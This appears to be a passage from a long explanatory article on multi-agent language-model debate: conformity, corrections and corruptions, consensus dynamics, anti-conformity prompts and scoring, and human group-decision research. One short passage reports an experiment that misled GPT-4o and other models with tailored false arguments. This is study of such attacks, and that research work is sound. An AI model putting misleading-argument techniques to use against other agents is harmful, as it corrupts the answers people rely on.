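Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. In each round, every agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. On average, three of the five answer correctly, so the expected weights after one round are 9 and 6, which is still 60 percent. If all five are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 73 percent. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47 percent. Discussion can change a particular group's belief a lot, but the gains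 and losses cancel on average, which makes the process a martingale.

The proof requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds for identical agents that all read each other. The more important assumption is that every answer adds the same weight, whether it is right or wrong, so an agent that cites the posting clause influences the others no more than one that missed it. If right answers were easier to defend and so attracted more weight, belief in them would rise. The proof leaves out the reasons agents give, so it doesn't show that reasons are useless in a debate.

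Discussion can also change the majority vote when the average belief stays the same. In the example, a majority vote is right 68.3 percent of the time before discussion and 67.5 percent of the time if the agents vote again after one round. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they have all read the same answers, so their votes are now correlated.

To test how much it would help if debate favoured correct answers, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. This raised Qwen's average score in five-round debates from about 71 to 83 percent. They also tried versions without the key, in which agents had to keep or adopt the majority's answer. These helped too, but none of these versions beat the 76.9 percent that Qwen scored by voting without discussion.

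### Corrections and corruptions

A change from a wrong answer to the right one is a correction, and the reverse is a corruption. Suppose five models discuss the last day to post the tenant's notice, and the correct answer is 25 April.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Corrections | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 April | 25 April | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | | |
| 2 | 30 April | 25 April | 25 April | 30 April | 30 April | 1 | 1 |
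| 3 | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April | 0 | 2 |

Two models are right in each of the first two rounds, but the totals don't show that A and C have swapped sides. By round three, no model gives the right answer. A majority vote would have been wrong at every stage, so the discussion didn't make its result worse. But the discussion removed the right answer for anyone who wanted to choose among the final answers, including a judge model that would have recognised the clause.

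Hao and colleagues tested how hard it is for a minority to prevail by giving copies of GPT-4o four constructed answers from other agents. When one of the four was right, the copy's next answer was right 14 percent of the time. This rose to 61 percent when two were right and 89 percent when three were right.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied full debates on six sets of questions. A minority that started with the right answer changed the group's final answer in 5.8 percent of debates and failed to do so in 13.5 percent. Debate corrected wrong initial majorities more often than it misled right ones. A wrong majority gave way to a right final answer in 20.7 percent of debates, and a right one gave way to a wrong answer in 3.6 percent. The exception was a set of ethical judgements, where discussion overturned right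 majorities in 12.3 percent of debates and wrong ones in 3.3 percent.

The overall gain calls for some caution. On the medical questions, the initial majority was right in only about 7 percent of debates, far below chance, so the count may have treated abstentions as wrong answers. Some groups could also look up documents or use a calculator. None of these figures show how many models would have corrected themselves if simply asked again.

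### Second thoughts, conformity and persuasion

Hao and colleagues made that comparison with five copies of GPT-4o. On each disputed question, every copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Stage | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
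|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Individual accuracy rose when copies read one another's work, so Choi's assumption of perfect neutrality doesn't quite fit here. But the majority vote was no more accurate after full discussion than after the copies reconsidered alone. Discussion changed 107 majorities from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57 percent more tokens.

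The three conditions also help separate conformity from persuasion. The 960 switches to bare answers described in the first section make up 29 percent of the cases in which a copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer after seeing the bare answers and switched only when it could also read the reasoning. These switches are the best candidates for persuasion, but they did no better than the switches to bare answers: 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

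One reason is that a wrong answer can come with a convincing argument. Hao and colleagues took cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it a single wrong answer from another agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64 percent of the time when it came alone, and 87 percent when it came with a plausible but false argument tailored to the question. Two newer models were harder to mislead, but the argument still raised the rate from 20 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Because the cases were chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses, these rates are weak evidence of how often models are misled in ordinary debates.

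### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Even without any arguments, a group of copies can turn a small shared preference into near-unanimity. Okawa describes this with an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. For a choice between two options, let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In simplified form, the value in the next round is

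tanh(Km + b)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here b is each agent's lean on its own, and K is the pull of the group. K grows with the agents' conformity and with the number of other agents each one reads, and it shrinks as the sampling temperature rises. The table shows a group with a very slight lean, b = 0.05.

| Round | Share choosing the first option, K = 0.5 | Share choosing the first option, K = 2 |
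|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 54.9% | 97.1% |

In a very large group, the behaviour changes sharply at K = 1, from a slight lean below that value to lock-in above it. The change is more gradual in a debate among three to ten models.

Okawa tested the equation on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two letters or deciding whether Jane or John should get a set of office tasks. The tests covered 11 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. As the equation predicts, and as in the stock-portfolio debates, weak preferences grew into near-complete consensus at low temperatures. In a more practical test, copies of GPT-3.5 judged pairs of answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and came to agree that the GPT-3.5 answers were better.

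Some of this agreement doesn't require conformity. At a low temperature, a model picks its most probable option nearly every time, so identical copies would agree even if they never saw each other's answers. When Okawa estimated conformity from the office-task debates, it was positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models, which is hard to reconcile with agents moving towards the group's choice. The agents also saw only one another's choices, so the equation leaves out the exchange of reasons, which is most of what a debate is supposed to add.

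### Premature consensus in failed debates

Pitre and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary tasks, including some in medicine, finance, ethics and programming. They ran 7,300 tasks with open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, many of them small by current standards. The models reached a wrong answer in 3,543 runs, and 3,211 of those failed runs lasted more than one round. They found premature consensus in 1,913 of these longer failed runs, or 59.6 percent.

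Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong, which the researchers and other models grouped into categories. Three people then independently examined 200 of the debates. The automatic labels matched the labels the three agreed on well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed categories.

It is less clear that premature consensus caused the failures. In a comparison across six sets of questions, a model labelled premature consensus in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. But the prompt for the failed debates told the model to explain a failure, while the prompt for the successful ones hid the outcome. Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 304 debates without showing it any of the outcomes. The debates came in pairs on the same question, with one ending in a right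 answer and the other in a wrong one. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between those with right and wrong answers.

The label apparently refers to agreement that nobody has checked, which can still be right. Such agreement may be worth preventing, but 1,913 is not the number of debates that more disagreement would have saved. Using seven agents instead of three, giving them roles or appointing a supervisor did not measurably reduce premature consensus. Giving them access to documents did, and it cut the overall failure rate on two sets of multi-document questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent.

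### Mixed models and hidden identities

Okawa's equation predicts that a panel of different models will lock in less easily, because the models differ in their leans and in how strongly they respond to the group. In a test with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek, trios of identical models ended with values of m between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the lean Okawa added. Mixed trios stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Varying the sampling temperature alone across identical copies also reduced bias and improved results in stock portfolios and in judging.

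Mixing models therefore weakens the drift towards a biased consensus but doesn't remove it. The trios' task had no right answer, so that experiment can't show whether mixed debates are more accurate. Pitre and colleagues' results can't show this either, because their mixed and uniform groups answered different questions.

Hiding which model wrote which answer might stop agents from deferring to a well-known model or clinging to their own view. Hao and colleagues list anonymity among the remedies that researchers have examined. It can't be a complete cure, because agents can still count how many others hold an opinion. In the debates by Choi and colleagues, the prompt already attributed each answer only to "one of the agents", though it did mark each agent's own previous answer.

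Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, warn that passing on only the answers models are confident in can make conformity worse, because models are often confident in wrong answers. They instead train a small controller to decide which other answers each model reads in the next round. The controller learns from debates with known outcomes, so it could in principle pull the debate towards right answers, which nothing in Choi's model does.

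### Telling models not to conform

Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather "agreeable". Prompts that encouraged the models to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers. Smit and colleagues varied agreement directly by telling agents what percentage of the time to agree with the others. They focused mainly on a design in which one agent answers, a "devil" opposes it and a judge decides. With its original prompts, this design was less accurate than the first agent's opening answer because the devil also opposed correct answers.

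Asking models to agree more with each other raised accuracy by about 15 points on a set of medical questions. At 90 percent agreement, this discussion design went from worst to best on the full medical test. Disagreement worked better on 50 arithmetic puzzles built to have a tempting wrong answer. The best setting for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B. To choose a setting, a developer would have to know in advance whether the questions were likely to have tempting wrong answers.

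Hao and colleagues predicted which copies were likely to switch answers and gave those copies a prompt that encouraged independence. Among the 20 percent most likely to switch, corruptions fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably change. The prompt helped by about 15 points when the researchers used the answer key to select copies that were right and at risk of switching. Predicting whether a copy should switch is much harder than predicting whether it will.

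Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements, while agents told to win send misleading messages. When the researchers instead told agents to help each other with truthful information, the agents detected errors better than with either of the other instructions.

### Scoring every round

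In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) combine a prompt against conformity with a new way of choosing the final answer. In the prompt, they warn each model that some agents may be malicious, forbid it to use the majority as a reason, and tell it to keep its own answer unless it can identify an error in that answer. They then choose the final answer using every round, whereas a normal debate uses only the last.

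Each agent's first answer gets 20 points. If the agent later changes its answer, the old answer loses 25 points and the new one gains 30. If it keeps its answer, that answer gains 20. Points from the second round count for half and points from the third for a third, because agents conform more as the debate goes on.

Suppose three of four models start with 25 April, and one of the three then switches to 30 April. A vote on the last round is tied. Under the scoring rule, 25 April gets 60 − 12.5 + 20 = 67.5 points and 30 April gets 20 + 15 + 10 = 45, so 25 April wins because of its earlier lead. But in the five-model debate above, scoring still picks the wrong answer, 30 April, by 122.5 points to about 36. The rule counts every switch as evidence that the new answer is better, so each switch from the right answer to the wrong one adds to the wrong answer's score.

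The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of questions after one round of discussion.

| Prompt | Vote on the last round | Score for all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain came from scoring. The prompt alone added less than two points, and it added nothing in two rounds of discussion on six of the sets. Cui and colleagues did not include a plain vote on the first answers, so scoring may have helped mainly by recovering the answers that such a vote would have chosen. Most debates also had four agents, a number that often produces ties, which the standard method breaks at random.

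The mix of agents was also unusual, since most panels combined the weak, dated Qwen1.5-7B with the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. Most test sets had only 80 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### The price of stubbornness

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt against conformity can make models stubborn on easy tasks, where the majority is usually right. On MATH-500 mathematics problems, using the prompt with an ordinary vote lowered accuracy after two rounds from 58.8 to 53.8 percent, a drop of four questions out of 80. They suggest that weaker models do not switch to a correct line of reasoning when they see one, and they offer a version of their method without the prompt for such cases.

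In one of their examples, the task was to decode a phrase by shifting each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". With the standard prompt, the agent accepted this answer. With the other prompt, which required it to look for mistakes, it rejected another agent's correct decoding and argued that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED".

A developer can limit the damage by holding fewer debates. *iMAD* (2025) notes that most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single model, often on questions that the model had already answered correctly. It proposes examining a single model's first response and starting a debate only if debate seems likely to help. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on only 1,048 of the 4,900 questions, so a rule that sent only disputed questions to debate would have skipped almost four fifths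 of them, including every question on which all five copies gave the same wrong answer.

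## Delaying agreement and protecting dissent

A prompt against conformity delays agreement by making each model harder to persuade. A group can also delay agreement by limiting who sees whose answers, or when they see them. Either way, the group faces a trade-off between exploration (trying options that may be worse than the best one found so far) and exploitation (using that best option and learning little about the others). A group that settles too early may miss something better, while settling too late wastes effort on options it should have dropped.

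### How near-copies take over a search

In evolutionary search, selection alone can cause premature convergence. In one common method, the program fills each place in the next generation by drawing two candidate solutions at random and copying the better one. If the best candidate makes up a share p of a large population, the chance that at least one of the two draws is a copy of it is 1 − (1 − p)², which is also its share of the next generation. If the best candidate starts with 1 percent of the population, it has 28 percent after five generations, 72 percent after seven and 99 percent after nine.

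The candidate only has to be the best of those present at the start to take over like this. Once its near-copies fill the population, combining two of them produces another near-copy. Most small changes to a near-copy make it worse, so selection removes the changed versions, and the program rarely reaches a better solution that is several changes away.

Programmers can slow this down by dividing the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Suppose ten islands form a ring, and each sends a copy of its best candidate to both neighbours every 50 generations. A strong candidate then takes 250 generations to reach the farthest island. Each island may still fill up with near-copies of one solution, but that solution can differ between islands, and candidates that arrive from another island can be combined with the local ones. The delay doesn't help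 if the first strong candidate was already the best possible one.

### Scientists who share every result

A community can also drop the better option even when all its members reason correctly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with simulated scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) compares these scientists to doctors choosing between two drugs.

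The doctors know that the old drug, A, works for 50 percent of patients, but they don't know whether the new drug, B, works for 50.1 or 49.9 percent. The true figure is 50.1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better. Each then updates their belief from their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

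If s of 1,000 patients respond to B, the result multiplies the odds that B is better by

(0.501/0.499)^(2s − 1,000)

Suppose only 480 respond. A result this poor or worse occurs in about one batch in ten, even though B is better. It lowers the odds that B is better by 15 percent, so a doctor who was 53 percent sure of B is now 49 percent sure and returns to A. If all the doctors see one another's results, this unlucky batch influences everyone at once. If they form a ring and see only their neighbours' results and their own, it directly influences only the doctor who treated the batch and the two neighbours.

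Dropping B is also harder to undo than keeping it. Patients who take A provide no information about B, so once every doctor has switched to A, nobody collects the data that could correct the mistake. If a few doctors continue with B, their results can eventually lead the others to return to it. Zollman found that sparser networks were slower to agree but more often agreed on the better option.

Stubbornness can have the same effect, because doctors with strong initial beliefs keep testing B after a bad batch. But in a later version of the model, communities of very stubborn scientists with few contacts often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. This lasting disagreement did not help, which is why researchers describe the useful kind of diversity as transient.

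The usual historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers concentrated on stomach acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, in work that began around 1979, established that bacteria were the main cause of ulcers. Philosophers have blamed the delay on the wide influence of Palmer's study. But papers from the decade before it suggest that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, so the case is weak evidence that sharing results caused the delay.

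### A benefit limited to hard problems

Zollman's original simulations used few scientists and two nearly identical success rates. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated them with a wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when B worked 51 percent of the time. When B worked at least 52.5 percent of the time, the two networks were equally accurate, but the ring was slower.

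Larger communities also had less to gain, because they produced more data in each round. The results below are for 100 scientists, with B at its original 50.1 percent.

| Network | Settled on the better option | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 99.12% | 20 |
| Ring | 100% | 1,977 |

The ring avoided an error in fewer than one run in a hundred, but took about 100 times as long. Smaller batches of data increased its advantage, because unlucky results are more common in small samples.

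Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring less accurate in this model, so they narrowed Zollman's result rather than reversing it. Their main objection is that sparse networks help only when good data are scarce, and it would be strange for scientists to ignore one another's results then. They suggest that scientists share everything but collect a minimum amount of data before anyone drops an option, or that some scientists keep testing the less promising one.

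The second suggestion needs volunteers. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tests a doubtful option bears the burden while the whole group learns from the result. Self-interested people may therefore explore too little. Zollman also warns that some ways of preserving diversity can polarise a community. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) weighs such methods against the harm of scientists being slow to accept a successful theory.

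Communities may already be sparsely connected because people associate with others like themselves. Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, simulated this with two social groups whose members were more likely to be connected to their own group. These clustered networks generally did better than random ones. But pressure to conform to one's own group impeded learning, especially in the clustered networks. Limited contact therefore protects dissent only if people within a cluster are free to act on their own evidence.

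### Copying and collaborating

Zollman's scientists choose between two options, but many problems have thousands of possible solutions. In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated 100 agents searching a rugged landscape, which has many peaks lower than the highest one. Each agent copied its best neighbour if that neighbour had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own solution. Well-connected groups improved quickly but ended up with worse solutions than sparsely connected ones, because agents abandoned promising areas to copy a moderately good solution.

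In 2012, Mason and Watts found the opposite of the simulations' result when they tested people. Groups of 16 searched a desert map for oil in a game of 15 rounds, and each player could see some of the others' locations and earnings. Networks that spread information faster did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the maps to favour exploration. They attributed this to how players divided their effort between exploring and copying, which the simulations had not represented accurately.

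*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers one way to reconcile the two results. Its simulated agents have different skills, and each can see some improvements that others miss. An agent can either copy a neighbour's solution or collaborate, which means keeping its own solution and asking its neighbours how to improve it. When agents only copied, a line in which each agent was connected only to its immediate neighbours did better than a fully connected group, but the reverse was true when they only collaborated.

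Copying also made the group's best solution worse than if the agents had worked alone, though it raised the average. Fully connected groups did well on both measures by collaborating first and copying later. A panel could follow the same order by having each model criticise and extend the others' drafts before anyone chooses a favourite. Models that see only one another's final answers can do little more than copy.

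This account fits the experiments but doesn't prove why Mason and Watts's groups succeeded, because players in the oil game couldn't ask others for suggestions. Whom people copy may also matter. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that sparse networks did better when agents copied the most successful member, while well-connected networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts.

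Sparse networks did have a clear advantage in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), an experiment with 180 data scientists. Participants chose which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, such as one predicting a company's weekly sales, so there were 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could change one variable or copy another person's model. Those in sparse groups saw the models of four fixed neighbours, while those in fully connected groups saw the four best models in the group.

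After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the connected groups than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse group was ahead in all eight pairs, both in its average solution and in its best one. The sparse groups' best solutions were 20 percent better on average, and four of the eight sparse groups found the best possible model, while no connected group did. If the networks had made no difference, the chance of one kind winning all eight pairs would have been less than 1 percent.

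Participants explored equally often in both kinds of group, but those in the sparse groups started from more varied models, so the same amount of exploration covered more possibilities. The rules were closer to those of Lazer and Friedman's simulation than to ordinary teamwork, because participants could copy one another's models but not discuss them, and the system undid any change that made a model worse.

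Groups can also lose diversity even when keeping it would do no harm. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed.

More contact may still help a group gather facts. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), networks of 16 people worked on a complex problem. People in densely clustered networks found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A group might therefore do best if its members share facts early but work out their explanations separately.

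### Working apart and comparing notes

A group can interrupt the connections between its members instead of cutting them permanently. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer tested this in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018). They gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some participants saw the other members' routes after every round, some only after every third round, and some never.

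Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but reduced the chance that anyone would find the best one. Groups with intermittent contact did about as well on average as those with constant contact, and found the best route about as often as those with no contact. In Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, one of the researchers explained that people working alone have to explore, but cautioned that the task was very stylised. Each route had an exact length, so participants could immediately recognise a better one, which is seldom possible with a forecast or a policy proposal.

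### Writing first, and the Delphi method

The simplest way to have people work separately at first is to ask them to write down their ideas before they talk. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four people who worked alone. When the researchers combined each set's lists and removed duplicates, they found that the people who worked alone had produced nearly twice as many different ideas. Later experiments by Diehl and Stroebe suggest that groups produce fewer ideas largely because members have to wait for others to finish speaking.

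More ideas don't guarantee a better choice. Writing down a preference can make people defend it, and Faulmüller's experiment showed that choosing a favourite before seeing all the facts can lead people to a worse decision. It therefore seems safer to ask for facts and options first, and for preferences only after everyone has read them.

The Delphi method extends the written stage over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. The coordinator usually reports the average or median of the final answers.

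In an early exercise that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody knew the true number, so there was no way to tell whether the experts had become more accurate as they converged.

Delphi groups have done fairly well in studies where the correct answers were known. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that they were more accurate than the average of separate first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These counts do not show how large the differences were. A later experiment by Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found no reliable gain when groups exchanged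 only numbers.

The kind of feedback people receive may matter most. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only a statistical summary, but their changes were more likely to improve accuracy. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a particular person, but a coordinator who reports only the average may still encourage people to conform.

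### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

An organisation can also improve decisions by appointing someone to argue against the favoured option. In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to continue working together.

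An appointed critic may help a group less than someone who really disagrees. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in two experiments. In the first, devil's advocates tended to make people think of more arguments for their original view, while sincere dissenters prompted them to think more broadly. In the second, a sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. One likely reason is that people feel less need to reconsider when they know the critic is playing a part.

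Those experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions rather than the accuracy of a final decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied the next step, the search for information, in 201 managers and employees working in groups of three. Groups tended to look for articles supporting the option they already preferred. Including a member who really favoured another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate.

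A sincere dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden-profile task. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members preferred different wrong candidates succeeded more often, because they discussed the information more intensively. Groups did better still when one member already preferred the right candidate.

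These results favour choosing members who already disagree rather than assigning someone to object. In a panel of models, the developer can keep the first answers and ask a model that gave a minority answer to defend it with evidence. If every first answer is the same, an appointed critic may be the only option. Adding a critic helped groups of GPT-4.1 agents in HiddenBench, but having every agent list its facts helped far more, so asking for facts works better when the problem is missing information.

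### When to stop

Once a group agrees, it should count the independent pieces of evidence for its answer rather than the members who support it. Three models that cite the same web page have only one source between them. Members who switched to the majority's answer after seeing it add no independent evidence unless they also checked the reasons for it. Keeping a record of each member's first answer and sources makes it easier to tell how much of the evidence is independent, although models that answered separately may still share a bias.

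The group can also keep a list of the facts, objections and options that members have raised. If a round adds nothing to the list and no objection remains unanswered, another round will probably just move members towards the majority. Li, Tao and colleagues gave this explanation for why a third round made their agents' forecasts worse. Members may be holding back doubts, so the group should ask for these in private before ending the discussion.

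Even a useful discussion may cost more than it is worth. Let q be the chance that another round changes a wrong answer to the right one, r the chance that it does the reverse, V the value of having the right answer, and c the cost of the round. Another round is worthwhile if

(q − r)V > c

Suppose a wrong date would cost the tenant £1,000 in rent. If q is 6 percent and r is 2 percent, another round is worth up to £40. In Hao's experiment with GPT-4o, q and r were equal for the majority vote, so discussion wasn't worth its cost. A developer can estimate both rates from similar questions with known answers. The developer must also account for any deadline, since the right date is useless to the tenant if the panel doesn't agree on it until 26 April.

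Further disagreement would waste effort if the two mistaken models had looked up the posting clause, confirmed the five-day rule and changed their answer to 25 April. A devil's advocate could still argue for 30 April, but would have no evidence to add and might talk one of the models out of the right answer. If the tenant suspects the landlord has since changed the rule, the tenant should ask the landlord, because another round of debate won't settle that.

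## A person choosing among several models' answers

If a panel displays its answers instead of merging them, the person gets the right answer only if at least one model gave it and the person picks it. The two rates multiply:

accuracy = (1 − β) × c

Here 1 − β is the panel's oracle accuracy, and c is how often the person picks a right answer when the panel offers one. In the test of 15 models on Colombian law, the oracle accuracy was 98.4 percent, and the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. A person choosing among the 15 answers would need a c of 0.905/0.984, or 92 percent, to match that model. Picking an answer at random gives a c of 76 percent, and following the majority gives 86 percent.

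Out of 1,000 such questions, 984 would have a right answer on display, and the person could miss no more than 79 of them. Adding a model can't lower the oracle accuracy, but it can add another wrong answer. If a larger panel raises the oracle accuracy from 95 to 97 percent and c falls from 90 to 88 percent, the person becomes slightly less accurate.

The formula leaves out people who reject every answer and supply their own. On a yes-or-no question, if every model gives the same wrong answer, anyone who rejects it is right.

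People who consult several models will often have to choose between different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models that each scored above 60 percent disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro and 17 to 32 percent of the science questions in GPQA. Consulting several models also seems common, at least among young users. *LLMartini* (2025), which presents an interface for comparing and combining models' answers, surveyed 383 people with an average age of 24, and 93 percent said they used two or more models at the same time.

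### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how the number of advisers affects a person's accuracy. They recruited 348 participants online, who each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each prediction, participants read a short profile, gave a first answer, read the advisers' predictions and explanations one after another, and answered again.

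The advisers were decision trees rather than language models. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three profile features that had influenced the tree most.

On the income task, people with one adviser were right 70.6 percent of the time and people with three were right 73.7 percent, a gain of about one and a half cases out of 50. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

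Participants' first answers were right about 64 percent of the time, less often than the advisers' answers. Even with three advisers, the typical participant in the dating task scored below the 70 percent they would have got by copying any one adviser.

### What people read into agreement

Tsuchiya and Baba then separated the cases where all three advisers agreed from those where they split two to one. The table shows how often people who were initially wrong switched to the right answer when the majority was right, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the majority was wrong.

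| Task | Switched to right answer, advisers agreed | Switched to right answer, advisers split | Kept right answer, advisers agreed | Kept right answer, advisers split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement was right, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. When the advisers agreed, underreliance fell and overreliance rose. The percentages are imprecise because the rates varied greatly between participants, who probably met few cases in which a unanimous panel was wrong and they were right.

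Following a unanimous panel was still sensible. The advisers were more accurate than the participants in those cases, and unanimous advice raised people's accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks. (On the income task, their first answers in those cases were already good.)

A single dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks, much as an ally did in Asch's experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views for this reason. But a dissenter didn't reliably help people choose well. When people's first answers on the reoffending task differed from the majority's, their final answers were right 67 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37 percent if one adviser dissented. The unanimous and split panels came from different cases, so this drop doesn't measure the dissenter's effect alone.

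When the five advisers split three to two, advice brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks, and people's confidence fell on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Such a split may also provide little evidence about which answer is right. If five advisers were each independently right 70 percent of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer would be right 98.6 percent of the time, a four-to-one majority 92.7 percent and a three-to-two majority only 70 percent.

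A two-to-one majority would also be right 70 percent of the time, yet people did benefit from advice when three advisers split two to one, which favours confusion as the explanation. However, the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated, and a case that splits five of them almost evenly is likely to be harder than one that splits three.

Participants with several advisers reported little social pressure. Their groups' average ratings of how pushy the advisers felt ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of the influence may therefore have been informational, although some people wrote that they felt obliged to go along with the majority. In a second study with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, which changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

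### Agreement that means nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 had given three separate verdicts on each car, one from the photographs, one from the technical details and one from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three.

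The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the other two agreed. Agreement between the other two was therefore no evidence that the combined verdict was right, but people still responded to their agreement.

| Verdicts from photographs and details | What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
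| Agreed | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Showing the agreement raised accuracy by 3.8 points on those cars, but only because the advice was usually right. Accuracy rose 9.2 points in the three quarters of cases where the advice was right and fell 12.5 points in the rest. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate model, showing the agreement would have raised accuracy only if the model was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

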